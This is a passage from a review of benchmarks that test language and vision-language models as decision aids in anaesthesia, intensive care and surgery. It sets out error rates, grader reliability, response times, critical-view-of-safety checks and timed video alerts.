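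Each answer gets separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for clinical correctness, support from the evidence and completeness. Each episode also gets a mark for whether the advice changed appropriately as the patient's condition changed. Huang and colleagues report safety separately so that readers can see dangerous answers even when the average score is good.

The cases come from four public research datasets. Software rules picked out 5,017 candidate moments when a reading stayed abnormal, the operation entered a new phase or a test result arrived. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, drafted questions and answers, and 11 anaesthetists corrected them. They spent 75 hours on 5,659 items, an average of 48 seconds each. Even the items on successive decisions took only 70 seconds on average. That is little time to check a treatment plan, and a hurried reviewer may miss errors in a fluent draft.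 Automation bias could therefore have affected the answer key, just as it could affect clinicians using such a system.

### How far to trust the grader

Marking thousands of free-text answers by hand would have taken too long, so the team trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do it. They trained it first on about 7,000 marked examples that anaesthetists had reviewed, then on about 4,000 pairs of answers that the anaesthetists had ranked.

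To check the result, three anaesthetists divided 217 answers among themselves and marked them. Their safety ranking correlated with the grader's at 0.80 for successive decisions but only 0.51 for single decisions (1 would mean the same order). The low error rates for single decisions are therefore less certain than the higher rates for successive decisions.

The correlation also shows only whether the grader ranks answers in the same order as an anaesthetist, not whether it uses the same threshold for a "major" error. A grader that was always one step too strict could still correlate well with anaesthetists while inflating every model's error rate. All 217 answers came from five open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, so the grader's agreement with anaesthetists on GPT-6 Astra's answers is unknown. The grader was also trained on cases from the benchmark, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge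 that their check does not show how it would perform on new cases.

These weaknesses matter more for the absolute figures than for large differences between models. The grader alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 17.5% and 66%, but it could explain one between 17.5% and 19.2%.

### From one decision to several

The table shows the share of answers with a major or critical safety error and, for the longer cases, the 95th-percentile (P95) latency per decision.

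| Model | Errors, single decisions | Errors, successive decisions | P95 latency, successive decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 17.5% | 74.3 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8% | 19.2% | 14.4 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.4% | 24.3% | 69.2 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6% | 32.5% | 34.4 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 38.5% | 101.4 s |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.1% | 40.1% | 22.9 s |
| Morpheus-32B | 56.9% | 66.0% | 86.9 s |

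Every model in the table did worse on successive decisions. GPT-6 Astra's error rate rose fivefold, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by less than a third. Morpheus-32B, a model specialised for anaesthesia, did much worse than the general models, as medically trained models did in the written crisis cases.

The two tests differ in more than the number of decisions. They use different combinations of datasets, so the patients and operations differ. The single-decision rate also counts errors in plans for reassessment, while the successive-decision rate covers only treatment decisions. Models also have to request patient information. GPT-6 Astra obtained only 62% of the relevant facts, compared with 84% for Claude Fable 5 and 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so part of the rise in its error rate may come from asking too little. But asking for more does not guarantee safe decisions. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical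 model, obtained 96% of the facts and made serious errors in 67% of its decisions.

The kinds of fault also differed between single decisions and longer cases. Huang and colleagues sorted the flawed answers, including those with less serious flaws, by their main fault. In the longer cases, GPT-6 Astra's main fault was misjudging how severe the problem was in half of its flawed answers, leaving out a necessary action in 23%, and recommending an inappropriate treatment in only 2%. In single decisions, omissions were the main fault in just 3% of its flawed answers. Omissions make the advice harder to check, because an anaesthetist will probably notice a wrong drug more easily than a missing step.

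The 17.5% is a rate per decision, so the chance of at least one serious error in an operation with several decisions is higher. Suppose an operation involves three treatment decisions and each has a 17.5% chance of a serious error, regardless of what happened in the others. The chance that all three are free of serious error is 0.825 × 0.825 × 0.825, or about 56%, which leaves a 44% chance of at least one serious error. At Claude Fable 5's rate, that chance is 57%.

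In practice the errors are probably not independent. Some patients are harder to treat, and a model's mistake about a patient at the first decision may carry into the next. If the error rate is the same at each of the three decisions, between 17.5% and 52.5% of operations would contain at least one error. The lower figure assumes that errors always occur together, three to an operation, and the higher figure assumes that no operation has more than one.

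A model's earlier judgement can influence its later ones. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B successive snapshots of data from 2,000 intensive-care patients and asked how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. When they also gave the model its own previous estimate, its new one became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Changing the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, while keeping the patient's data the same, raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. Instructing the model to put the evidence first did not solve the problem.

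All eight models in that study became less accurate on average when they saw their earlier estimates. But they were small open models, and Qwen3-8B predicted little better than chance to begin with, so a stronger model might rely less on its earlier guess. If errors cluster in this way, fewer operations would contain an error, but each error would be harder to catch, because a clinician who asked the same assistant again would probably get the same wrong answer.

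### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Kahyaoglu and colleagues took a screenshot at each of ten stages fixed in advance, whether or not anything was going wrong, while Huang and colleagues looked for moments when something had changed for their *AnesTRACE* cases. GPT-5's scores also fell around abrupt changes, so it would probably have scored lower on screenshots chosen in the same way as the *AnesTRACE* cases.

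Differences in marking widened the gap between the two results. The *AnesTRACE* grader compares each answer with a list of required elements, so it can detect a missing one. The transplant anaesthetists had no such list and could easily miss an omission in a fluent, accurate answer. The headline figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 1.2% is a share of individual ratings and the 17.5% is a share of decisions. Counting replies that at least one expert rated "dangerous" raises the transplant figure to 6%.

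Neither study tested the other's model, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra gives worse advice than GPT-5. *AnesTRACE* is better evidence about advice when a patient's condition changes, because it has many more cases and checks for omissions. The transplant study is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a general chatbot can describe a complicated monitor accurately. In both studies, a model that had read the data correctly could still recommend the wrong treatment.

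### Text instead of images, and the value of memory and tools

The five open models that Huang and colleagues tested with both plots and written measurements, including Qwen3.5-9B, all did better with the written measurements. Serious errors fell by 5 to 15 percentage points and average scores rose by 4 to 19 points, but serious error rates with text still ranged from 28% to 74%.

The text improved Qwen3.5-9B's diagnoses much more than its treatment decisions. Its score for correct diagnosis rose from 15 to 59 out of 100, while its score for correct treatment rose only from 35 to 42. The comparison did not include the leading models. GPT-6 Astra would probably gain less from text, because it reads plots far more accurately than Qwen3.5-9B, which got only 54.5% of the values right.

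For the longer cases, the team removed parts of a system built on Qwen3.5-27B. The complete system made serious errors in 32.5% of decisions. Removing its memory of its earlier advice raised the rate only slightly, to 35.3%, but made its advice much less consistent over time. Removing access to drug labels, guidelines, the textbook and the research literature raised the rate to 43.8%. Preventing the model from requesting information about the patient raised it the most, to 54.3%.

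This suggests that, for a hospital, connecting a model to the patient's record may matter more than giving it a medical library. It also suggests that a phone chatbot could do much worse than the same model in a connected assistant unless the user types in everything relevant, which few people would have time to do in an emergency.

### Thirty seconds

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 had some of the lowest error rates but were too slow for the 30-second limit that Huang and colleagues set. In the longer cases, their P95 latencies were more than twice the limit. Even on the written summaries, with nothing to look up, P95 latency was 33.4 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 40.0 seconds for Claude Fable 5.

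The limit is one anaesthetist's working target, and no single limit could suit every problem. An answer after 74 seconds is soon enough if a patient's temperature is slowly falling, but if the heart has stopped, the team should have started chest compressions long before 30 seconds have passed. The measure also leaves out the time the anaesthetist needs to read the answer and act on it.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks like the best compromise, with a P95 latency of 14.4 seconds and an error rate of 19.2%, close to GPT-6 Astra's. However, the same model drafted the benchmark's questions and answers and much of the material used to train the grader. Anaesthetists corrected all of this, but traces of the model's style and clinical preferences may remain, which could raise the scores the grader gives it.

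The tests ran with the models' extended reasoning switched off where possible. Longer reasoning might have reduced some models' errors but would have slowed their answers, so the results may understate how well the models can perform when there is more time.

Some hospitals will want a model that runs on their own computers, so that patient data stay on site. Huang and colleagues consider Qwen3.5-9B the most practical starting point for this because it is small and has a P95 latency of 27.2 seconds. But it made serious errors in 61.9% of its successive decisions, and they describe it as far from ready for patient care.

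### Ventilator waveforms and intensive-care records

Other tests on device data come mostly from intensive care, where patients also depend on ventilators and drug infusions but decisions are usually less hurried than during an operation. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Agent Ventilator Decision Support with Contextual Bandit Preference Learning*, tested whether the structure around a model can make its advice safer. In their system, one module reads a picture of the ventilator's pressure and flow waveforms, others identify the problem and propose settings, and ordinary rule-based software checks the proposal. If a clinician rejects it, the system revises the part they objected to.

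Clinicians rated the safety of GPT-5.2's proposals at 2.43 out of 5 when the model worked alone and 4.46 inside this system. The system mattered more than the choice of model, since a small Qwen model inside it scored 4.12 for safety, far above GPT-5.2 alone. Removing the waveform pictures lowered GPT-5.2's overall rating from 4.11 to 3.62, so the pictures contributed something beyond the numerical data.

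This is encouraging, since a hospital can add fixed checks to any model. But the system was slow, taking an average of 305 seconds to complete one adjustment when running on small models and a single graphics card. It also learns each clinician's preferences, so high ratings may partly mean that it proposes what the clinician would have done anyway. Li and colleagues also measured how closely its proposals matched the settings that staff recorded next, so a proposal could score well by matching a setting that was wrong.

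*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by using hindsight. Senior physicians reviewed the whole intensive-care stays of 94 patients. For each of 930 half-hour periods, they listed which actions would have helped and which staff should have avoided. They judged 5% of the actions staff had taken to be potentially harmful. The models received only the information available at the time.

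GPT-5.4 did best at finding helpful actions when it had a structured memory of the patient's trends and main events. It then recommended 53% of the actions the physicians wanted, compared with 30% when it received the full record. But the share of its recommendations that matched the list of actions to avoid also rose, from 30% to 47%. The models also tended to keep their first interpretation of a patient after later evidence had contradicted it.

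The 47% is not directly comparable with the 5% for staff, because physicians judged the staff's actions one by one, while software compared the model's recommendations with the list by similarity of wording. The software may have counted a small, cautious dose of fluid as the large one the physicians had warned against. The physicians, unlike the model and the staff, also knew how each case had turned out. Still, a rate this high is a reason for concern even if the software overcounted considerably.

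### Infusion pumps and the limits of agreement

*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) tested a task-specific model, not a language model, on recorded monitor and infusion-pump data from 1,008 patients in six Chinese hospitals. The model combines fixed rules with neural networks and recommends changes to anaesthetic and circulation drugs. The researchers counted a match when it and the anaesthetist made the same decision within a five-minute window.

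For propofol, the drug that kept these patients asleep, the system and the anaesthetists agreed on 91% of decisions to adjust the dose, but on the direction of the change only 69% of the time. Agreement was only 17% to 30% for three drugs that raise or lower blood pressure or speed up the heart. The system recommended such drugs more often than the anaesthetists gave them.

The difference makes sense because the system adjusts propofol largely to keep a brain-activity reading between 40 and 60, which is a well-defined task, while low blood pressure can have many causes. The anaesthetist may know that the surgeon is about to stop pressing on a large vein, or may prefer to give fluid. A rule that recommends a drug whenever the pressure crosses a threshold ignores such information. A language model could in principle use it if someone supplied it, but the *AnesTRACE* results show that good information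 does not ensure the right treatment.

Low agreement does not prove that the system was wrong, because the researchers chose not to have experts review the disagreements. The anaesthetists may have been slow to treat some patients, or the system may have recommended treatment too readily. Its propofol recommendations came about 78 seconds before the anaesthetists changed the dose, but the records don't show when the anaesthetists decided to make those changes. Finding out whether earlier treatment helps would require a trial on patients, like those researchers have run for blood-pressure prediction.

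### When the advice changes the patient

All the tests so far are limited by their use of recorded cases, in which the patient's course is already fixed. If a model recognises bleeding at the first decision point and recommends blood, but the real team waited ten minutes, the record at the next decision point shows a patient who has gone without blood for ten minutes. The model must then manage the results of a delay it advised against. The real team's good treatment also hides the effect of a model's bad advice.

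*AnesTRACE* also does not test whether a model would notice the problem unprompted. Each request for advice comes at a preselected decision point, so the request itself is a hint that something may need attention. Choosing when to speak is a separate skill, which researchers have tested mainly on surgical video.

In a simulator, a language model's advice can take effect. *VentAgent* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used software that simulates the lungs and circulation of patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid and become stiff. Higher ventilator pressures can improve oxygen levels but may injure the lungs, while gentler settings protect the lungs but can let carbon dioxide build up, which makes the blood acidic. The language model changed the ventilator settings every 30 minutes for 24 simulated hours, and each change affected the patient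 data it received next.

GPT-4o-mini, given only a few worked examples, let the blood of severely ill simulated patients become dangerously acidic 37% of the time. When the researchers divided the work among several copies of the model, each responsible for one aim or for checking the others, this fell to 8%, and breaches of the limit on breath size fell from 19% to 1%. GPT-4o-mini was already an old, small model by then, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of dividing and checking the work than for what current models can do.

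The simulated patients also followed the software's equations, without the faulty sensors and unexpected events of a real ward. Hao and colleagues plan to try the system next on a mechanical test lung. Even then, their setting would differ greatly from an operating room, where a bleeding patient can deteriorate badly well before the next 30-minute adjustment.

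## Tests on surgical images and recorded video

In the monitor tests, models often read the data correctly and then chose the wrong treatment. With surgical video, many errors come earlier, because the model doesn't recognise what is in the picture. Surgeons can make the same kind of mistake. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes a 2003 analysis that traced 252 bile duct injuries mainly to errors in recognising the anatomy. A system that recognised the anatomy reliably could therefore be very useful. This section mostly covers vision-language models, with some task-specific models for comparison.

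### Naming and locating instruments

In June 2025, the German Cancer Research Center published an early baseline, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Surgical Data* (Mayer, Rädsch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, simple questions about pictures of bowel operations that needed no medical knowledge, such as how many instruments were visible. The models did about as well as they did on everyday photographs, but much worse than people. On questions that required medical knowledge, scores fell as the questions became harder, and on the critical view of safety the models were barely better than chance.

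Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026), in *Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, tested three small open models on 1,125 images from robot-assisted prostate removal. The images showed 2,861 instruments of seven kinds. Without extra training, Qwen2.5, the best of the three, missed 1,170 instruments. Another 1,313 times, it drew a box in the right place but gave the wrong name. LLaVA1.5 listed all seven kinds of instrument for every image.

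After training on 2,324 similar images, Qwen2.5 missed 329 instruments and gave 249 wrong names. Grounding DINO, a system built only to find objects in images, did slightly worse after training on the same images, with 351 misses and 299 wrong names. But it drew only 56 inaccurate boxes around correctly named instruments, compared with 140 for Qwen2.5, and mistook the background for an instrument less than half as often. Accurate boxes are much more important for pointing out a duct than for counting instruments.

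*How to "train" a surgeon?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents SurgKnowBench, the broadest of these tests, which covers seven kinds of operation. The best of the 17 models tested scored 26.1 out of 100 for naming instruments, on a measure that weights rare and common instruments equally. Always giving the most common answer scored 13.5. These scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do, because most of the 17 models were small or old, and the only two proprietary ones were the cheap GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

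### Recognising the phase and the anatomy

Before a system can advise a surgeon, it has to identify which phase the operation has reached. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surg-R1*, tested models on this task using Cholec80, a public collection of 80 recorded gallbladder operations. From single images, GPT-5.1 identified the phase correctly 49.7% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 52.4%, and the team's own model, Surg-R1, 80.9%. Surg-R1 is a small open model that the team trained further on surgical images and about 320,000 worked explanations, most of them generated by the model itself.

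Gastric bypass was harder, and Surg-R1 scored 49.9% and GPT-5.1 29.0%. A closing stapler can appear in several phases of that operation, so a single image may not be enough to identify the phase. A system that retains information from earlier in the video, as *SurgStream* does, should have an advantage.

The gap was widest when the models had to name the instrument, its action and its target together. Surg-R1 got all three right in 51.7% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 8.2% and GPT-5.1 in 6.8%. The general models often reported that an instrument was cutting or stitching tissue when it was only near it. During an operation, this error could produce a false warning that tissue was being cut.

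Surgeons would probably care most about how well a model identifies anatomy at risk of injury. On this task in *SurgAtlas* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 51.0 out of 100 for keyhole surgery and 59.0 for open surgery. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on the same collection of videos scored 58.8 and 67.2. But on questions that required reasoning about the operation, the fine-tuned model scored only about 38, while GPT-5 scored about 50. Surgical fine-tuning seems to improve a model's visual recognition more than its reasoning.

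In *Distilling Expert Surgical Knowledge*, Maack, Graß and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model on bowel cancer surgery to name a highlighted structure and explain why it mattered. Before fine-tuning, the model called almost everything "mesentery", the tissue that anchors the bowel, and a surgeon gave its answers an average of 1.05 out of 5. Afterwards the average was 4.50, although the model still sometimes confused left-sided operations with right-sided ones.

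The highlighting already showed where the structure was, and finding it is often the hard part. *CasCVS-Net* (2026), a task-specific system for the critical view, addresses the difficulty of locating and outlining the small structures that matter most for safety.

### Answers guessed from the question

A model can also answer correctly without using the picture. Bipolar forceps mostly seal tissue with an electric current, so a model asked what the bipolar forceps are doing can guess from the name. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this with pairs of questions that had the same image and the same answer. One question in each pair named the instrument, and the other identified it without naming it, for example as the tool in the red box or in the surgeon's right hand.

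The test covered five small models, two of them built for surgery. After fine-tuning on the ordinary questions, all five scored 3.7 to 8.0 percentage points lower on the neutral questions than on the ordinary ones. PaliGemma2 was the most accurate, at 77.6% on ordinary questions and 73.9% on neutral ones.

On ordinary questions about actions, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it. When the questions were worded neutrally, it scored 29.7 with the image. Unfamiliar wording may explain part of that drop, since the model had trained only on ordinary questions, but it can't explain how the model scored 72.6 without the image. The image mattered much more for questions about where one structure lay in relation to another.

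Newer models may rely less on such guesses. But any test whose questions name the instrument could overstate how well a model interprets images, so a high score from a newer model would need the same check. A surgeon who asks "Is this the cystic duct?" also suggests an answer. *SurgCheck* did not test leading questions of this kind, but a model that relies on wording might agree with the surgeon even when the surgeon is wrong.

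### Splitting the critical view into checks

To judge the critical view, a model must find small structures, see how they relate and decide whether anything is still hidden. *Sum-of-Checks* (You, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) makes this judgement easier to inspect. The researchers worked with surgeons to write a list of yes-or-no checks for each of the three conditions, and gave each check a fixed weight. The model answers every check with a short reason, and "uncertain" counts as no. The weights of the checks that passed are then added up by ordinary arithmetic.

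Clearing the triangle between the gallbladder, its duct and the liver has six checks, whose weights add up to 1:

- The liver is visible through the triangle (0.3).
- Little fat or fibrous tissue remains in it (0.2).
- No continuous sheet of tissue covers it (0.2).
- The triangle is in the picture (0.1).
- The camera angle is good enough to judge (0.1).
- No instrument blocks the view (0.1).

In the paper's example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes to the liver check and the three checks on the picture, but no to both checks on remaining tissue. The total was 0.6, above the cut-off of 0.5, so the triangle counted as cleared, which matched the experts' judgement. But the same answers would also pass a triangle still covered in tissue, as long as some liver showed through and the picture was good. A malignant hyperthermia rubric that gives 90% to an answer without dantrolene has the same weakness.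 Making the vital checks compulsory would fix it. Even without that change, a surgeon can see from the list of answers that something is wrong.

You et al. tested the method on 791 images from Endoscapes2023, another public collection of gallbladder operations. They measured mean average precision, which shows how well a model ranks images that meet a condition above those that don't. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of images that meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.9 when simply asked for a verdict and 37.0 with the checks. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 29.7 to 36.9.

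Those gains depended on showing the model four well-chosen examples. Without them, GPT-4.1 mini scored 30.5. The models reliably judged whether the picture was clear and unobstructed, but were much less reliable on the anatomy, which matters more for deciding whether to cut.

### Two impressive percentages

Surg-R1's results look far better. Jiang and colleagues report 92.5% accuracy on the critical view at West China Hospital and 87.4% at Nanfang Hospital, which they describe as approaching expert level.

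However, these figures seem to count answers about single conditions rather than judgments of the whole view. At Nanfang, Surg-R1 was right 89.7%, 96.6% and 75.9% of the time on the three conditions, and 87.4% is the average of those scores. If the test asked about all three conditions for every image, the model got all three right in between 62% and 76% of images. The test was also probably very small. Every score for a single condition at Nanfang is a whole number of twenty-ninths, which suggests 29 images, so one image would change such a score by over three percentage points.

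Some of the scores may not reflect an ability to tell good views from bad. On the first condition at Nanfang, Surg-R1 and four other models all scored 89.7%. At West China, four models tied at 84.3%, and Surg-R1 scored 84.8%. Models would get identical scores like these if they gave the same answer for every image and that answer was usually right. Surg-R1 clearly beat all the others on the second condition, with about 97% at both hospitals, so it had probably learned to assess that condition.

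SurgKnowBench shows that accuracy can be misleading. Three of the models it tested were 71.2% accurate in rating the critical view, the same score they would have got by always giving the most common rating, and their agreement with the experts was no better than chance. GPT-4o-mini made a more dangerous error by often giving credit for conditions the surgeon had not met, and only 15.6% of its ratings were right.

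### How often "safe to cut" would be wrong

A surgeon needs to know how often the model is wrong when it reports that the view is adequate. This depends on the model's sensitivity (the share of adequate views it recognises), its specificity (the share of inadequate views it rejects) and the share of views that are adequate in the first place. Writing these as Se, Sp and p, the share of "adequate" verdicts that are wrong is:

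(1 − Sp)(1 − p) / [Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)]

Neither *Surg-R1* nor *Sum-of-Checks* gives any of the three for the whole view. Other collections give a rough estimate of p. The largest, from a challenge run by SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, contains videos of the 90 seconds before the surgeon places the first clip. Three experts rated each video. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports that the experts found the view adequate in only 62 of the 300 test videos, or 20.7%. The paper also used parts of two other collections, where the shares were 25% and 30%.

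These shares are surprisingly low, given that surgeons can achieve the view in around 90% of patients. Xiang and colleagues point to video reviews in which surgeons often believed they had done so when they had not. An independent check could therefore be valuable, but it would have many chances to approve an inadequate view by mistake.

Suppose Surg-R1's accuracy applied to the whole view, and equally to adequate and inadequate views. In 1,000 operations like those in the SAGES test videos, 207 views would be adequate. At 92.5% accuracy, the model would correctly approve 191 of them and wrongly approve 59 of the 793 inadequate views, so about 24% of its approvals would be wrong. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of adequate views and for 87.4% accuracy.

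| Views that are adequate | Wrong approvals at 92.5% accuracy | Wrong approvals at 87.4% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20.7% | 24% | 36% |
| 30% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 8% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

The same model could thus be nearly always right for a very careful surgeon and wrong a quarter of the time for an average one. Even when p is known, accuracy alone doesn't determine how many of a model's approvals are wrong. If 20.7% of views are adequate, a model with 92.5% accuracy would give no wrong approvals if it erred only by rejecting adequate views, but 27% of its approvals would be wrong if it erred only by approving inadequate ones.

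Xiang and colleagues set the threshold of their own task-specific model so that it would approve about 10% of inadequate views, a common way to limit such errors. They report that it approved 54 of the 300 test videos, and 25 of those approvals (46%) were wrong. Its sensitivity was 47% and its specificity was 89%. Its accuracy was 81%, but a program that rejected every video would have scored 79%.

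In the 700 development videos, 29% of the views were adequate. Sensitivity and specificity were almost the same there, yet only 32% of approvals were wrong. A hospital therefore can't take the share of wrong approvals from a published study unless its own surgeons achieve an adequate view about as often as those in the study.

Bile duct injuries are rare, so most operations with an inadequate view must end without one, even if a model wrongly approves the view. But a wrong approval may stop a surgeon from looking again in the few cases where a second look could prevent an injury.

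### Views on which experts disagree

One of the three experts had judged the view adequate in 39 of the inadequate SAGES test videos. The model approved 8 of these disputed videos (21%), but only 17 of the 199 (9%) that no expert had passed. It therefore erred more often where the surgeon might also be unsure. All 8 disputed videos it approved lacked something important. In five, most of the experts had not seen two and only two structures entering the gallbladder, and in the other three the triangle was not clear.

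Xiang and colleagues argue that a better model would not remove this problem. Their threshold fixes how many inadequate videos the model approves overall, and the model approves the ones that look most like adequate videos. The more closely a model's scores follow expert opinion, the more of its wrongly approved videos will be disputed ones. The researchers prove this under simplifying assumptions about how the experts vote. The trend across 11 versions of their model was in the same direction, but it was too uncertain to confirm the theory.

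As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues set a stricter threshold, with a separate limit for disputed videos. This cut wrong approvals of those videos from 8 to 2. But the model then approved only 6 of the 62 adequate views at a point when the evidence supported approval, down from 22, and 7 of its 15 approvals were still wrong. The stricter threshold removed good approvals at about the same rate as bad ones. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a useful check will need a model with better visual perception.

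### General models, specialists and new hospitals

Training on surgical images usually helps, but general medical training is less useful. Mayer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for medicine did worse on surgical questions than general models of the same size, and the medical models in SurgKnowBench had no consistent advantage.

Task-specific models do not always score far above general models on the critical view. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on Endoscapes2023, seven task-specific models scored between 28 and 44 in mean average precision. General models using the *Sum-of-Checks* method scored 34 to 37 on other images from the same collection, after seeing only four examples. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures*, trained a vision model called ZEN on over four million images from more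 than 21 kinds of operation. It beat earlier surgical models on most of 20 tasks but scored only 38.6 on the critical view in another collection. The best entry in the SAGES challenge reached 69. These scores are only roughly comparable because the collections differ.

A model's accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital. Surg-R1 recognised the phase of gallbladder operations 79.8% of the time on a separate set of videos from Strasbourg, almost as often as on Cholec80, whose videos also come from Strasbourg. At Renji Hospital in Shanghai, its accuracy was 57.7%. In prostate surgery, its accuracy at recognising actions fell from 48.1% on the public collection to 32.9% in Hong Kong.

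Surg-R1 still outperformed every other model tested at these hospitals, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were not tested because privacy rules prevented the team from uploading the images to outside companies. The hospital tests also covered only gallbladder and prostate surgery, both of which were in the training data, so they don't show how the model would perform on an unfamiliar operation. It may perform poorly, given that the small model called almost everything "mesentery" before it was trained.

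General models have improved since most of these tests. *MedClaw* (August 2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini models in a test on recorded operations, including long brain operations. Letting a Gemini model crop the picture, inspect individual frames and look things up improved every aspect of its answers, compared with answering in one pass. Zhang and colleagues also gave tools to the older models they tested, which mostly improved instrument naming but did not consistently improve judgments of the critical view. Sometimes a model saw something correctly but then went with guideline text it had looked up instead.

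Current models can therefore score higher than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. However, GPT-6 Astra read monitor plots well in *AnesTRACE* but still located heart structures poorly on ultrasound. Progress with charts and text may not carry over to anatomy, so a hospital would need to test a new model directly on surgical images.

### What a recording leaves out

All these tests used images that people had selected. You and colleagues used key frames that experts had labelled, and every SAGES video ends at the first clip, so the test setup reveals when the decision comes, as in *AnesTRACE*. How often blood, smoke or a dirty lens appears depends on which images were collected. A model that has processed few images of heavy bleeding may fail when the surgeon most needs help.

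Surgeons who are unsure can also wipe the lens, pull the gallbladder the other way to see behind it, or clear a little more fat and look again. A model judging a recording has to answer from the picture it gets, even when the most useful response would be to ask for a better view.

Finally, the model's answer cannot affect the recorded operation. According to Xiang and colleagues, no critical-view dataset records whether the patient's bile duct was injured, so a "correct" answer only means that it matched the judgment of experts who watched the same video. A recording also cannot show whether the model's approval would have led the surgeon to clip sooner, or whether its warning would have led the surgeon to stop and look again. Researchers can observe such effects when surgeons use a system on patients, as they have already done with task-specific overlays.

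## Tests on streaming video: whether a warning comes in time

During an operation, a model must pick out the moments that matter from the video so far, whereas researchers do this themselves when they select images for a test. The model should stay silent most of the time and give one warning when something happens, while the warning is still useful. Suppose a surgeon asks for an alert when the clip applier appears. An alert before that is false, and one thirty seconds later may come after the clip is already on. Repeating the alert every second while the instrument stays in view would distract the surgeon.

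Simple accuracy, already misleading for the critical view, is even less useful here. A system that makes one decision a second makes 2,700 in a 45-minute operation. If only one event needs a warning, nearly all of those decisions should be "no alert", so a program that never gave an alert would be right more than 99% of the time. *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models* (2026) guards against such misleading scores by checking how well answers given without the video would do. Many tests also don't check whether a model can stay silent. According to *InteractionBench* (2026), a test of real-time video systems, no earlier question-answering test on streaming video included recordings that called for no response.

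*MOSS-Video-Preview* (2026) divides delay into the time the computer takes to produce an answer and the time between the event and the model's decision to respond. A faster computer may not shorten the second part. A model can raise its accuracy by waiting until the event is over and the evidence is clear, so a useful test has to score content and timing together.

### General models and timed warnings

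*MedStreamBench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines 22 medical datasets into 5,419 questions about what has happened, what is happening, what will happen and when to give an alert. In the alert questions, a vision-language model follows a video as it unfolds and answers "no alert", "uncertain" or "alert". One score compares the time of its first alert with the expected time, and another measures whether it keeps answering "alert" afterwards. Leading general and medical models did much worse when they had to work from a stream or decide when to alert than when they had the whole video.

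Rewarding a model for continuing to alert makes sense for a persistent danger such as bleeding, but less sense for the arrival of an instrument. *SurgStreamer*, which uses the same three answers, counts repeated alerts as false.

The most detailed results for leading general models come from outside surgery. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models on 481 videos that led up to an accident and 259 uneventful ones, mostly from cars and homes. Each model received three seconds of video at a time, along with its own notes on the earlier footage. It had to give a warning after the danger became visible but at least one second before the accident.

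Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning before 94% of the accidents. Its first warning came at the right time in only 31%, and in 20% it also named the right danger. That was the best result of any model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped select the videos, which may have favoured it. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same three figures were 80%, 28% and 14%, and it gave at least one false warning in 47% of the uneventful videos. The more sensitive models missed fewer accidents mainly because they gave warnings before any danger was visible.

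The kind of scene made a large difference. On home and surveillance videos, Claude Opus 4.7 timed its first warning well in 56% of cases and gave false warnings in 23% of uneventful clips. On dashcam videos, the figures were 6% and 82%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary traffic looks much like traffic just before a collision, while an infant climbing out of a crib immediately looks unusual. Surgery is probably closer to driving, because cutting the right duct and cutting the wrong one can look very similar.

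None of the clips showed an operation. The 33 healthcare clips were AI-generated scenes of events such as falls and choking, with no uneventful ones to test for false alarms. Speed and cost were also obstacles. In May 2026 the fastest model took a median of 3.5 seconds per answer, which might be acceptable for anaesthesia advice but not for a warning that a surgeon is about to cut. At the reported prices, checking the video once a second for 45 minutes would cost about $1,100 with Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models may be better at this task, as they are at reading monitor data.

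### Training a model to answer within a window

Ma and colleagues built *SurgStream* to improve timing in surgical video. When a phase ends, SurgStream adds a summary to its written memory. The summary might record that dissection lasted from 01:45 to 12:14, during which a grasper pulled back the gallbladder 13 times and a hook sealed tissue on it once.

To teach the model when to reply, the researchers gave each reply a window from the earliest acceptable second to a deadline. In every round of training, they picked a new target time from the window, favouring early ones. With their formula, about half of the targets for a reminder with a 60-second window fall in the first seven seconds. The model learns that a range of times is acceptable but that earlier is better.

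The team made 11,667 questions, alerts and memory tasks from 85 recorded gallbladder operations, and 1,893 of these had a response window. The table gives percentage scores on the 21 test operations. A "timed answer" responds to a pending question, such as one about when a phase will start. An "alert" reports a new phase or gives a reminder to prepare for the next one.

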